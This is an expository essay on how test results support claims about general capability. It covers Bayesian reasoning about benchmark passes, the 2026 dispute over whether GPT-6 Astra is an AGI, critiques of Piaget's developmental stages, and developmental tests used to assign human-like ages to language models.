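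The correlation between matrix test scores and other abilities in people may not hold for AI systems, because people have broadly similar brains and upbringings. A programmer could write software that only solves matrix puzzles. It might outscore nearly everyone on the test and be unable to define a single word. That combination would be very surprising in a person, which is why a matrix score is evidence of general ability in people.

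The meaning of a matrices score can differ between groups of humans. James Flynn reported in 1987 that young Dutch men who took a version of Raven's test in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those who took it in 1952. He didn't believe that one generation had become so much more intelligent than the last, and concluded that such tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. Others attribute part of the rise to schooling and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles. If the meaning of a score can change within one country in thirty years, interpreting a language model's score requires separate evidence. Models that score higher on one AI benchmark tend to score higher on others, but researchers have to establish those correlations and their causes from data on AI systems.

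### How much a pass should change an estimate

A Bayesian calculation shows how much one pass is worth. Suppose that before the test an observer gives a system a 10% probability of being at some general level. Of the systems that are at the level, 95% would pass. The observer also needs the pass rate of lesser systems, meaning those below the level. By Bayes' theorem:

P(level | pass) = P(pass | level) × P(level) ÷ P(pass)

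If half of the lesser systems pass, P(pass) is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.545, and the probability that the system is at the level rises from 10% to 0.095 ÷ 0.545, or about 17%. If only 5% of lesser systems pass, P(pass) is 0.14 and the probability rises to about 68%. The two results differ only because lesser systems pass at different rates, and the system's own score could be the same in both cases.

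Using odds makes it easier to add a second benchmark to the calculation. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A pass multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 for the easier test and 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 for the harder one. Passing a second benchmark multiplies the odds by the same ratio again if it has the same pass rates and is independent of the first. Independence means that among systems at the level, and also among lesser systems, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass the other. If every system that passes the first benchmark also passes the second, the second pass leaves the odds unchanged.

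| Result | Probability of the level if half of lesser systems pass | If 5% of lesser systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 17% | 68% |
| Two passes, independent benchmarks | 29% | 98% |
| Two passes, redundant benchmarks | 17% | 68% |
| One failure | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Real pairs of benchmarks usually fall between the extremes. Suppose that 80% of the systems below the level that passed the harder test also pass a similar second one, while systems at the level still pass it 95% of the time. The second pass then raises the probability that a system is at the level from 68% to only about 71%. This may be the case for two sets of grid games, because a method that works on one is likely to work on the other.

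The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, so two people can agree about everything the test showed and still reach opposite conclusions. With the harder test, an observer who starts at 1% ends at 16%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 95%.

For one pass to raise the observer's confidence from 10% to 95%, no more than about 0.6% of lesser systems could be able to pass the test. If none of *n* independent lesser systems passes, the 95% upper limit on their pass rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so the tester would need about 540 of them without a single pass to show that the rate is this low. Far fewer than 540 independent advanced models exist, and many of the existing ones share methods or training data. In practice, the tester therefore has to rely on an argument about how the test works, and the chess example shows how such an argument can fail.

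The share of systems below the level that pass a benchmark can also rise over time. Once the benchmark becomes famous, developers have reason to train systems for tasks like those in it.

### When a failure counts for more

The last row of the table shows that failing can be much more informative than passing. On the test that half of the lesser systems pass, a pass nearly doubles the odds that a system is at the level, but a failure divides them by ten, because a system at the level has only a 5% chance of failing. Passing and failing are equally informative on the harder test, where a pass multiplies the odds by 19 and a failure divides them by 19.

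A necessary task is one that every system at a given level can do. Failing it under fair conditions rules the level out, but passing it may prove very little. For example, if "competent adult" includes being able to follow a simple written instruction, a system that can't do this isn't at that level, but one that can may still lack nearly all the other abilities the level requires.

Failing a task is weak evidence that a system is below a given capability level if systems at that level would often fail it too, as with tasks that only exceptional people can do. Suppose that 20% of systems at the level pass a very demanding task and 2% of lesser systems do. If a system initially has a 10% probability of being at the level, a failure lowers that probability only to about 8%, whereas a pass raises it to about 53%.

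A failure is also weak evidence about ability if the marking program or the harness caused it. Before treating a failure as decisive, the tester should check that the system understood the task and had the aids that the definition of the level allows. If the tester relaxes the conditions to ensure this, they should do the same for the comparison group. Otherwise, the results can't be used to assign a level defined relative to human performance.

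### The dispute over Astra and AGI

All these difficulties arose at once when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition of AGI and closed with the phrase "AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler, who cites The New Stack's coverage.

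OpenAI did not declare that it had achieved AGI. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, which described particular skills and benchmark results. Headlines that attributed the claim to the company therefore went beyond its own documents.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties are a good reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on Huang's judgement, though they don't make him wrong.

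Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had said the same twice before. One of those times, in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra could do this in theory, but that it remained hypothetical until someone built such a business with an AI model. By Huang's March definition, then, a benchmark of grid games was hardly relevant, and the relevant evidence didn't exist.

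Brockman's case is harder to assess because he seems to have had more than one idea of AGI in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that he linked the start of the "AGI era" to a model's ability to use a computer as a person does, while the OpenAI charter's definition concerns economically valuable work in general. Business Standard lists some launch results that bear on both. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These tasks are much closer to paid work than those in ARC-AGI-3. But without results from skilled office workers on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 41.4% is far below human performance or above it, so the score can't establish whether Astra meets the charter's definition.

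The ARC-AGI-3 result at least had a human comparison. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but repeated its statement from the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and the foundation acknowledged that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, so in Messick's terms they under-represent the construct.

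The foundation had also expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, but that prediction was wrong. The score could mean either that Astra is more general than its designers' critics thought possible or that learning these games efficiently takes less generality than the foundation supposed.

There is some evidence for the second. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an unverified 95% on the easier public games with the Schema harness. If Sol counts as a lesser system, at least one lesser system can come close to the maximum with suitable software. An observer who initially gave the claim a 10% probability, and guessed that a fifth of lesser systems could pass under similarly generous conditions, would raise that probability to about 35%. This is a large increase from one benchmark, but the claim would still be more likely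 false than true.

ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% appears to fall short of that requirement. The shortfall is strong evidence against calling Astra an AGI only if it is fair to expect a general intelligence to manage with its own written notes, as the Standard harness requires. ARC Prize hasn't said what score would count as solving the benchmark, so we can't yet use this requirement to decide whether Astra qualifies.

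The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied to both executives. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC-AGI success impressive but denied that it was proof of AGI. He welcomed signs that the model builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. He considered the key question to be how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. His reply to Huang, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, was sharper: "no evidence and no definitions". He and two colleagues had already argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

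Results outside ARC-AGI-3 were mixed. If the jump on the games reflected a general gain in ability, we would expect gains on most other demanding tests under Cronbach and Meehl's approach. OpenAI's own figures show improvements in several specialised fields. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, 61, on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and scored lower on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These results don't rule out a high level for both models, but they count against reading the increase on ARC-AGI-3 as an equally large increase in general ability.

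Marcus proposed a different test, a list of ten tasks on which he and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage made a bet at the end of 2024. He estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI. Varied tasks cover more of general ability than one kind of game does, but failing some tasks on this list is much stronger evidence against general ability than failing others. Roytburg mentions three of the tasks in connection with a definition of AGI as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult": mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most well-educated adults can do the first two, so a system that fails them probably falls short of that definition. Failing the third is weak evidence because very few adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester similarly complains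 that several items on the list describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also told Roytburg that AI had not reached AGI. He had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. A competent adult can do this task alone. But Halperin used GPT-5.6, so his experience is evidence about Astra only if Astra would have needed the same help.

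## How developmental psychologists assign stages, and why critics object

For much of the twentieth century, developmental psychologists assigned children to general levels based on short tasks with counters, sticks or clay. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the best-known levels, dividing childhood into four stages. A stage is a period in which a child's thinking is supposedly organised in the same way across many tasks.

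| Stage | Approximate age | What the child can do, according to Piaget |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | birth to 2 | acts on things within reach and gradually learns that hidden objects still exist |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | uses words and images for absent things, but judges by appearances |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | reasons logically about actual objects |
| Formal operational | from 11 or 12 | reasons about hypotheses and works through possibilities systematically |

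An "operation" is an action that a child can carry out and undo in thought, such as adding and taking away. Piaget treated the ages as averages. He accepted that children in New Guinea might reach a stage earlier or later than children in Geneva, but held that the stages would come in the same order.

### From a row of counters to a stage

Psychologists usually tell the preoperational and concrete operational stages apart with a conservation task, which tests whether a child knows that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. JoVE, a publisher of videos on scientific methods, demonstrates a version with counters:

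1. The examiner lays out four red counters and, parallel to them, four blue ones, so that the rows match one to one and are equally long.
2. The examiner asks whether one row has more or both have the same number. The analysis leaves out children who get this wrong, because they may not be able to compare the rows at all.
3. While the child watches, the examiner pushes the counters in one row together.
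4. The examiner asks the same question again.

Many children of four or five now say that the longer row has more. As *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* explains, Piaget called such children "preoperational" because they judged number by length. He called them "operational" once they said that the rows were still equal, usually at six or seven.

From one wrong answer about the counters, the examiner concludes that a girl doesn't understand that number is conserved, then that she can't mentally reverse a change, and then that she is preoperational. That stage implies that she will also have trouble with tasks she hasn't tried, such as arranging sticks by length.

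### Does a stage explain anything?

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, distinguished three uses of the word "stage". One use is as a metaphor that suggests development without referring to anything measurable. He thought Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development came close to this, since a child's stage didn't imply any particular moral behaviour. Another is as a description, in which the theorist divides a gradual change into convenient segments, and different divisions may be equally valid.

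A stage explains behaviour only in the third use. For this use, Brainerd required a description of some behaviour that changes with age, proposed causes for the change, and a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviour. His example was salamander embryos, whose movements the biologist G. E. Coghill had divided into five stages. Coghill tied each stage to events in the nervous system, which a researcher can observe without watching the embryo move, so it is informative to say that an embryo bends because it is in the flexure stage.

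Piaget's stages had no such independent measure. The girl is supposed to say that the longer row has more because she is preoperational, but the examiner knows that she is preoperational only because she says this. Brainerd concluded that "she does x because she is in stage S" means no more than "she does x".

He thought this mattered in schools too. Some early-childhood curricula followed the principle that nothing should be taught beyond a child's current stage. If stages are only descriptions, that principle loses its justification, and a teacher who applies it may withhold lessons the child could understand.

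### Piaget's five criteria

Piaget had not identified the specific causes of each stage, but he proposed five criteria for showing that his stages were real:

- **Invariant sequence:** children everywhere acquire the abilities in the same order.
- **Cognitive structure:** each stage has its own organisation, which Piaget described in the language of algebra.
- **Integration:** each stage incorporates the one before it.
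- **Consolidation:** each stage completes its own abilities while preparing those of the next.
- **Equilibration:** thinking settles into increasingly stable states, so rapid change should alternate with calm.

Brainerd argued that invariant sequence, integration and consolidation all amount to predictions about order, and that the tasks often guarantee that order. He called this a measurement sequence, which occurs when a later task consists of an earlier task plus something else.

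Piaget's account of number is an example. At first, children can't match two rows one to one. Later they can match them, but think the equality is lost when someone spreads one row out. Finally they can match the rows and also recognise that they stay equal. Suppose that a researcher gives 100 children one task for matching and another for conserving the match, with these invented results:

| | Fails conservation | Passes conservation |
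|---|---|---|
| Fails matching | 30 | 0 |
| Passes matching | 25 | 45 |

The finding that no child passes conservation but fails matching follows from what the tests measure, so it isn't a discovery about children. A child who can't establish that the rows are equal has no equality to conserve, and any valid pair of tests would give the same result in any country. If five children did pass conservation and fail matching, the researcher would have to conclude that at least one of the tests had given wrong results, so no result could count against the predicted order.

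Children everywhere also learn to add before they multiply, but nobody takes this as proof of an "addition stage" in the brain. If multiplication is repeated addition, the order needs no explanation. Psychologists still have to explain how children learn each skill and why 25 of the children in the table haven't yet taken the further step.

Brainerd objected that Piaget's algebraic account of cognitive structure described tasks rather than children. In one of Piaget's problems, a snail crawls along a strip of card while the card slides along a table, and the child has to work out how the snail moves relative to the table. There are four possible transformations, which are to leave both movements unchanged, reverse the snail's, reverse the card's, or reverse both. Piaget reported that children don't solve this problem until adolescence, and attributed their success to a mental structure with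 the same four transformations. But the task with two rows of counters also has this structure, because each row can be lengthened or shortened, and children pass that task years earlier.

Thomas Berndt, a psychologist at Yale, replied that the snail problem requires a child to combine two kinds of reversal, whereas the counters require only one. This is a good answer, but it relies on analyzing what the child has to do, because the algebra of the task alone would not have revealed the difference.

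Brainerd accepted that equilibration could provide evidence for stages. If many abilities appeared at nearly the same time, around age seven, they might well have a common cause, as the bodily changes of adolescence do. But the research he reviewed showed gradual change. Some concrete operational abilities appeared before school age, most emerged at various points over the primary years, and a few came so late that they overlapped with the formal operational stage.

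### One piece of clay, three questions

Horizontal décalage is the finding that a child solves one task but fails another that, according to a stage theory, needs the same reasoning. The classic example comes from Piaget's work with Bärbel Inhelder. An examiner shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage, and asks whether the two pieces still contain the same amount of clay, weigh the same, and would push aside the same amount of water.

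A child can answer all three questions by reasoning that nobody has added or removed any clay. Yet children usually accept that the amount is unchanged first, then the weight, then the volume, with traditional ages of about 7, 9, and 11 or 12. A nine-year-old tested with the same clay on the same afternoon might therefore look concrete operational on amount and preoperational on volume.

Brainerd thought the step from amount to weight was another measurement sequence, because the weight test also requires a child to understand a pan balance. John Flavell, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, disagreed. He expected the same order even among children fully competent with scales. He also suspected that weight might come first in some environments, and that someone would then "prove" this order logically necessary.

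Changing the questions can also shrink the gap between the ages at which children grasp conservation of weight and conservation of volume. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who worked in Geneva, cited research there that found one form of volume conservation at about eight, the same age as weight conservation. Other Genevan research found a harder form of weight conservation that appeared at about the same age as the later form of volume conservation. An age for "conservation of weight" therefore means little unless the exact question is specified.

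Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, explain why such gaps are awkward for Piaget. In his model, a new logical structure should spread quickly through a child's thinking, so when a six-year-old first conserves number, her other abilities should soon follow. They report that researchers had never found such synchrony across diverse domains. Even conservation of number, of amount and of length developed at noticeably different times. Piaget responded that this unevenness was impossible to explain.

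Some studies seem to show synchrony because they calculate correlations across children of different ages. Kurt Fischer and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between shoe size and a sequence of classification skills in children aged two to seven. Nobody thinks one mental structure produces both, but both increase with age. If each had a correlation of 0.94 with age and they had no other connection, they would still correlate at 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, with each other. A better test compares children of the same age, or follows individual children to see whether their abilities change together.

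Researchers can also record the unevenness instead of assigning a single stage. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* describes an experiment with seven conservation tasks. A child who passes all seven is a "total conserver", one who passes none is a "non-conserver", and everyone else is a "partial conserver". The middle category reflects décalage, but it groups a child who passed one task with a child who passed six.

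### Weaker stages, and the effect of support

Fischer and Bullock concluded that "children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined". Children's behaviour changes gradually, their abilities develop at different rates in different domains, and different children develop in different ways.

Fischer and Bullock accepted some regularities weaker than stages. Within a domain, similar children usually acquire abilities in an orderly sequence, such as understanding conservation of amount, then weight, then volume. Some steps bring new kinds of ability, not just more of the old ones. Many abilities, though not all, also seem to change relatively fast during certain periods, which begin at about 4, 6 to 7, 10 to 12 and 14 to 16 years old in middle-class Western children. Fischer and Bullock called these periods "levels" to avoid the stronger claims attached to stages.

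They admitted that most researchers hadn't said how large a change must be to count as a new level. Studies of infants suggested two possible signs: a spurt on a continuous scale of development, and a brief drop in the stability of behaviour across tasks. Either sign could fail to appear, so observing one is better evidence of a new level than a label that a theorist adds after seeing the data.

Whether a sequence is universal depends partly on how broadly researchers describe it. Fischer and Bullock imagine a boy who first understands the role of father in pretend play, then mother, and then how a father might direct a mother. A girl begins with mother, adds father, and ends with a mother directing a father. The children's sequences differ in detail, but they are the same if researchers describe both as "one role, two roles, two roles in relation". If the description is broad enough, almost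 any two children will appear to share a sequence, so agreement at that level is weak evidence that the sequence is universal.

A child's level also varies with the help available. Fischer's research group studied how children aged 1 to 12 understood social roles, such as doctor and patient. In the high-support condition, the examiner acted out a story that required a particular step in the developmental sequence and asked the child to act it out too. In free play, children made up their own stories with the same toys. In a third condition, the examiner asked them for the best story they could make up.

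At the early steps, nearly all the children reached the same highest step in every condition. The results began to differ at the step that typically emerges at about age four, when children can relate two roles to each other. From that step on, most children did better after seeing the story than in either of the other conditions, and the gap grew at later steps. Lack of effort probably does not fully explain the gap, which remained when the examiner asked for a child's best story.

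Fischer later called a child's best performance with support the "optimal level" and the best without it the "functional level". Fischer and Bullock reject the question of which is the child's true level. In their view, competence belongs to a child in a particular context. If a girl can complete a puzzle when her father lines up the pieces, that ability matters more to a teacher planning the next lesson than to someone deciding whether to leave her alone with the puzzle.

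### Changing the test and the diagnosis

If a small change in procedure produces a different stage, the original diagnosis may have depended on something other than reasoning. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso tested this with transitive inference, the ability to work out from A > B and B > C that A > C. Piaget thought that preoperational children couldn't do this. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that many of them failed because they forgot the first two comparisons.

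Their 1971 experiment used five coloured rods of different lengths. A box hid most of each rod, so children couldn't see which was longer. Children aged four to six practised the four neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E) until they remembered them reliably. Then they answered questions about all the pairs without feedback.

The important comparison was between B and D. The children had never seen those two rods together, and each had been the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter in another, so a child couldn't answer by remembering that B was always "long" or that D was always "short". With only three rods, a child could have answered that way, because the first would always be the longer and the last always the shorter. The four-year-olds compared B and D correctly 78% of the time, the five-year-olds 88% and the six-year-olds 92%, where guessing would give 50%.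 Their accuracy largely matched how well they remembered the pairs that linked B to D.

This is strong evidence that poor memory can hide an ability to combine comparisons. It is weaker evidence of logical inference, because training may lead children to imagine the rods in a line and read off the answer. Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues reported in 1991 that pigeons that have learned overlapping pairs also usually choose B over D. Piagetians could accept the percentages and still deny that four-year-olds understood why B had to be longer.

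When an adult deliberately rearranges a row of objects and then repeats a question, a child may reasonably think the adult wants to discuss the rearrangement. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson therefore varied whether the change in a conservation task looked deliberate. In their 1974 experiment, 80 children aged between about four and six each did tasks on number and length under two conditions. In one, the experimenter made the change deliberately, as usual. In the other, a "naughty teddy" escaped from a box and disturbed the materials, apparently by accident.

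About 70% of the answers were correct after the teddy's accident, compared with about a third after the deliberate change. JoVE's demonstration with 20 children aged four to six found a similar difference, with 62% correct against 12%. The counters and the question were the same in both conditions, so a teacher who used only the standard version would have classed many more children as preoperational. But many answers were wrong even with the teddy.

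Other changes to the question also help. Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)* cites a 1984 study by Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant, in which younger children succeeded more often when the experimenter asked only once, after changing the materials. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with class inclusion, the understanding that a class has at least as many members as any of its subclasses. An experimenter shows a child five asters and three tulips and asks whether there are more asters or more flowers. Children under eight typically say asters, perhaps because they take "flowers" to mean only the tulips. When Guy Politzer made the question clearer, children succeeded at five or six.

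An easier procedure can also produce correct answers for the wrong reason. A child distracted by a teddy might repeat "the same" without having noticed what happened to the row. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by including changes that did alter the number of objects. In those cases, children answered less accurately in the accidental version, so the teddy seems to have distracted some of them from the change. The 70% from the 1974 experiment is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many children understood, though some of the correct answers may still have reflected understanding.

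### Should a child have to explain the answer?

If a child says the rows are still equal but can't say why, some researchers count the answer alone, while Piagetians usually want an adequate explanation too. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes the three kinds of reasoning Piaget had in mind. The child might say that nobody added or removed anything (identity), that one row is longer but has wider gaps (compensation), or that pushing the counters back would restore the original row (reversibility).

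The dispute is about whether it is worse to pass a child who lacks the ability (a false positive) or to fail a child who has it (a false negative). Requiring children to explain their answers catches lucky guesses, but it also fails those who understand conservation and can't put it into words. In 1973, Brainerd argued for scoring only children's judgements, because a test that demands explanations partly measures language.

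The scoring rule can change how many children pass a conservation test. In a hypothetical group of 100 children, 60 understand conservation. If researchers count only answers, the test might miss 10% of those 60 and wrongly pass 25% of the other 40, so 64 children would pass. If researchers also require an explanation, the test might miss 40% of the 60 and wrongly pass only 5% of the other 40, so 38 would pass.

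| | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Children who understand and pass | 54 | 36 |
| Children who don't understand but pass | 10 | 2 |
| Total who pass | 64 | 38 |

From the same test results, a researcher using a lenient scoring rule would report that most of the children conserve, while one using a stricter rule would report that most don't. They would also disagree about the age at which half of all children reach the concrete operational stage. A stricter rule makes more sense when a pass will be used as proof of understanding, and a more lenient one when failing would keep a child out of a class.

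A follow-up task can sometimes reveal a child's reasoning without asking the child to explain it. Karmiloff-Smith described an experiment with a balance whose pivot is off-centre. Seven-year-olds and twelve-year-olds can both learn to make it balance by multiplying weight by distance, and their correct answers look identical. If the arms are 10 and 20 centimetres long, for example, four weights on the short arm balance two on the long one, because each side comes to 40. The experimenter then asks the child to add two more weights. Seven-year-olds put one on each side, which makes the sides 50 and 60 and tips the balance, while twelve-year-olds don't make this mistake.

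Karmiloff-Smith also gave an example of a success that disappears with age. Children under three can appear to conserve number because they don't look at the ends of the rows. At about four they begin to pay attention to length and start to fail. Counting only correct answers would make the four-year-olds look less advanced, even though they have noticed something new.

### Replies in defence of stages

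Several commentators on Brainerd defended stages against the charge of circularity. Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, pointed out that scientists used atoms and genes to explain observations before they could measure either independently. He also said that "she's in a grumpy mood today" is a modest explanation of why a boss was rude, since it suggests that the rudeness wasn't a single incident and that the employee hadn't caused it. Tracy Kendler argued that placing a child in a stage isn't circular if it predicts what the child will do on other tasks or later in life, because those predictions can be wrong.

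This answers part of the objection. "She failed because she is preoperational" is still an empty explanation if that failure is the only evidence for the stage. If she also fails at classification and ordering, the stage label starts to be informative. But its value then depends on whether these failures occur together, and décalage suggests that they often don't. In his commentary, Fischer likewise thought that Piaget's structures could count as explanations, but that many of the resulting predictions were false.

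The dispute over structure resumed in a *Continuing commentary* (1982), where Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont asked why, if the structure is only in the task, a description of the task that seems obvious to a psychologist isn't obvious to a young child. Brainerd replied that this difference is what needs explaining. Psychologists can describe a problem with algebra, but that doesn't show that children have the algebra in their heads.

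Some evidence also linked stages to age. Herman Epstein, a biologist at Brandeis University, cited a study of children aged six to eleven with IQs of 160. Their mental ages ran from about ten to eighteen, yet none showed formal operations until close to age eleven. If general intelligence alone were enough for formal operations, some of the younger children should have shown them. This suggests an age-related limit, though it doesn't show that abilities on either side of it develop together.

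Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado's *In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996) answers ten common criticisms. They argued that Piaget cared about the order of development, not exact ages, so early success on a simpler task doesn't refute him. They also thought that many simplified tasks measure a different ability. For Piaget, a child who understands conservation of number must see that two rows *have to* be equal in number, not merely believe that they are. Lourenço and Machado therefore put great weight on children's explanations and on avoiding false positives.

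Lourenço and Machado denied that Piaget's theory requires children to acquire all the abilities of a stage at once. They took "concrete operational" to describe a form of reasoning, which a child may use with clay before using it with water. This interpretation makes the theory compatible with décalage, but it also means that a teacher who learns that a child reasons this way about clay can no longer infer much about how she reasons about anything else.

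The Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which Michael Commons and colleagues developed, accepts that cost and grades tasks before it grades performances. One task is a full order more complex than another if it meets three conditions:

- it is defined in terms of two or more actions from the order below;
- it organises those actions;
- it does so in a way that isn't arbitrary.

A child solving 4 × (3 + 5), for example, has to coordinate addition and multiplication. Adding first gives 4 × 8 = 32, but multiplying only the 3 by 4 and then adding 5 gives the wrong answer, 17, so the order matters. A page of separate additions and multiplications takes longer, but has no higher order of complexity because the child can do them in any sequence.

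The model assigns a stage to a performance based on the most complex task the person completes correctly. A girl can therefore perform at a higher stage in arithmetic than in moral reasoning without contradicting the model. Researchers grade each task's order of complexity before anyone attempts it, instead of inferring it from the results, so they can test whether higher-order tasks are in fact more difficult.

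In effect, the model makes measurement sequences the basis of the scale, so it depends on a correct analysis of what each task contains. Berndt had noted that a child who memorises multiplication tables might multiply before learning to add. Fischer reported, more surprisingly, that preschoolers managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before they managed one with two. His group had predicted this from its analysis of the skills involved, although the two-doll story looks like part of the three-doll story.

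### What a stage claim still needs

Psychologists still disagree about how much of Piaget's theory to keep, but someone who wants to call a seven-year-old "concrete operational" should be able to meet these requirements:

- **A stated meaning.** The label might describe one performance, summarise many, or name a cause. If it names a cause, there must be evidence for that cause besides the answers it is meant to explain.
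- **Results on several tasks.** These should include tasks that played no part in assigning the stage, and each result should be visible, so that a pass on amount can't hide a failure on volume.
- **Agreement beyond age.** Abilities that supposedly belong together should go together among children of the same age.
- **An order that could have turned out otherwise.** If one task contains another, finding them in sequence is a check on the tests.
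- **Known support.** The report should say whether the child had a model, hints or practice, and preferably give her results both with and without them.
- **A check on both kinds of error.** Clearer questions and lighter demands on memory help to find children whom the usual test misses. Cases where the quantity really changes help to find children who say "the same" whatever happens.

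## Developmental tests and stages applied to AI systems

Researchers have used tests derived from research on children to compare GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with six-year-olds and with 20-year-olds. A developmental age is a general capability level, because people who hear that a model is "like a six-year-old" will expect it to do about as well as a six-year-old on tasks nobody has tried. GPT-4 can't be generally like both a six-year-old and a 20-year-old, so it matters how researchers arrive at these ages.

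### How GPT-4 came to be 20

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built the *CogLM* benchmark from Piaget's theory. They started with 12 abilities from his four stages and dropped two that involve reflexes and movement, because most models work only with text. More than 20 experts then wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions on the other ten. One question, on conservation, is what happens to the total mass of a stone when someone cuts it in two. Another, on reversibility, is when a plane took off if it landed at 10 a.m. after a six-hour flight.

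To link scores to ages, the researchers gave people aged 6 to 20 a questionnaire with ten questions on each ability. They received 207 completed questionnaires and kept 141, discarding any that took less than ten minutes. Older participants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.74 between age and score.

Wang and colleagues corrected all scores for guessing. On a question with *k* options, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(*k* − 1), so a person who guesses at random averages zero. They used 80% of the questionnaires to fit a formula that predicts age from a person's scores on the four stages. For the remaining 28 or so people, the order of predicted ages closely matched the order of real ages (rank correlation 0.94), but a rank correlation doesn't measure how many years the predictions were off.

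| | Object constancy | Conservation | Planning | All ten abilities | Assigned age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | −4.0% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 52.1% | 68.4% | 20.6% | 54.6% | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0% | 65.9% | 6.7% | 64.0% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 59.4% | 84.7% | 20.0 |
| Human adults | 100.0% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 93.7% | 21.5 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had cognitive abilities comparable to those of a 20-year-old. The relative weights and results they published are enough to work out roughly what their formula must be, with *S*₁ to *S*₄ as the percentage scores for the four stages:

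age ≈ 3.7 + 0.0256 × (*S*₁ + 2.6*S*₂ + 1.4*S*₃ + 2.5*S*₄)

A program that picks answers at random scores about zero on every stage, so the formula gives it an age of nearly four. A perfect score gives an age of 22.9, so neither a 50-year-old nor any future model, however capable, could be assigned a higher one. Planning has so little influence that if GPT-4 had guessed on all the planning questions, its age would have dropped only from 20.0 to about 18.7.

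The formula for assigning an age is based on people, whose abilities tend to grow together, and it is unreliable when a model's abilities don't. OPT 6.7B, a small model from 2022, received an age of six and a half although it did slightly worse than chance on questions about object constancy. One of those questions, which ordinary six-year-olds can answer, asks whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth.

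Some questions also don't measure the ability they are supposed to. One question for the sensorimotor stage, which covers the first two years of life, is about the colour of snow. A one-year-old can't answer it, and a language model can answer it from having read "white as snow". The answer format also affects scores. When the researchers asked the smallest OPT model to choose a letter, instead of comparing the probability it assigned to each full answer, its score on this set of questions fell from 38.7% to zero.

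### Four chatbots and a change of format

In *Species of Mind* (2025), Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues gave four chatbots an 85-problem test of cognitive development and compared them with adolescents and university students who had taken it.

| | All domains | Algebra | Matrices | Visual and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.0 | 90.4% | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 87.9% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
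| Grok 4 | 78.9% | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 66.1% | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| University students | 69.6% | 93% | 90% | 74% |
| 18-year-olds | 56.5% | 82% | 72% | 62% |
| 15-year-olds | 45.9% | 69% | 52% | 58% |

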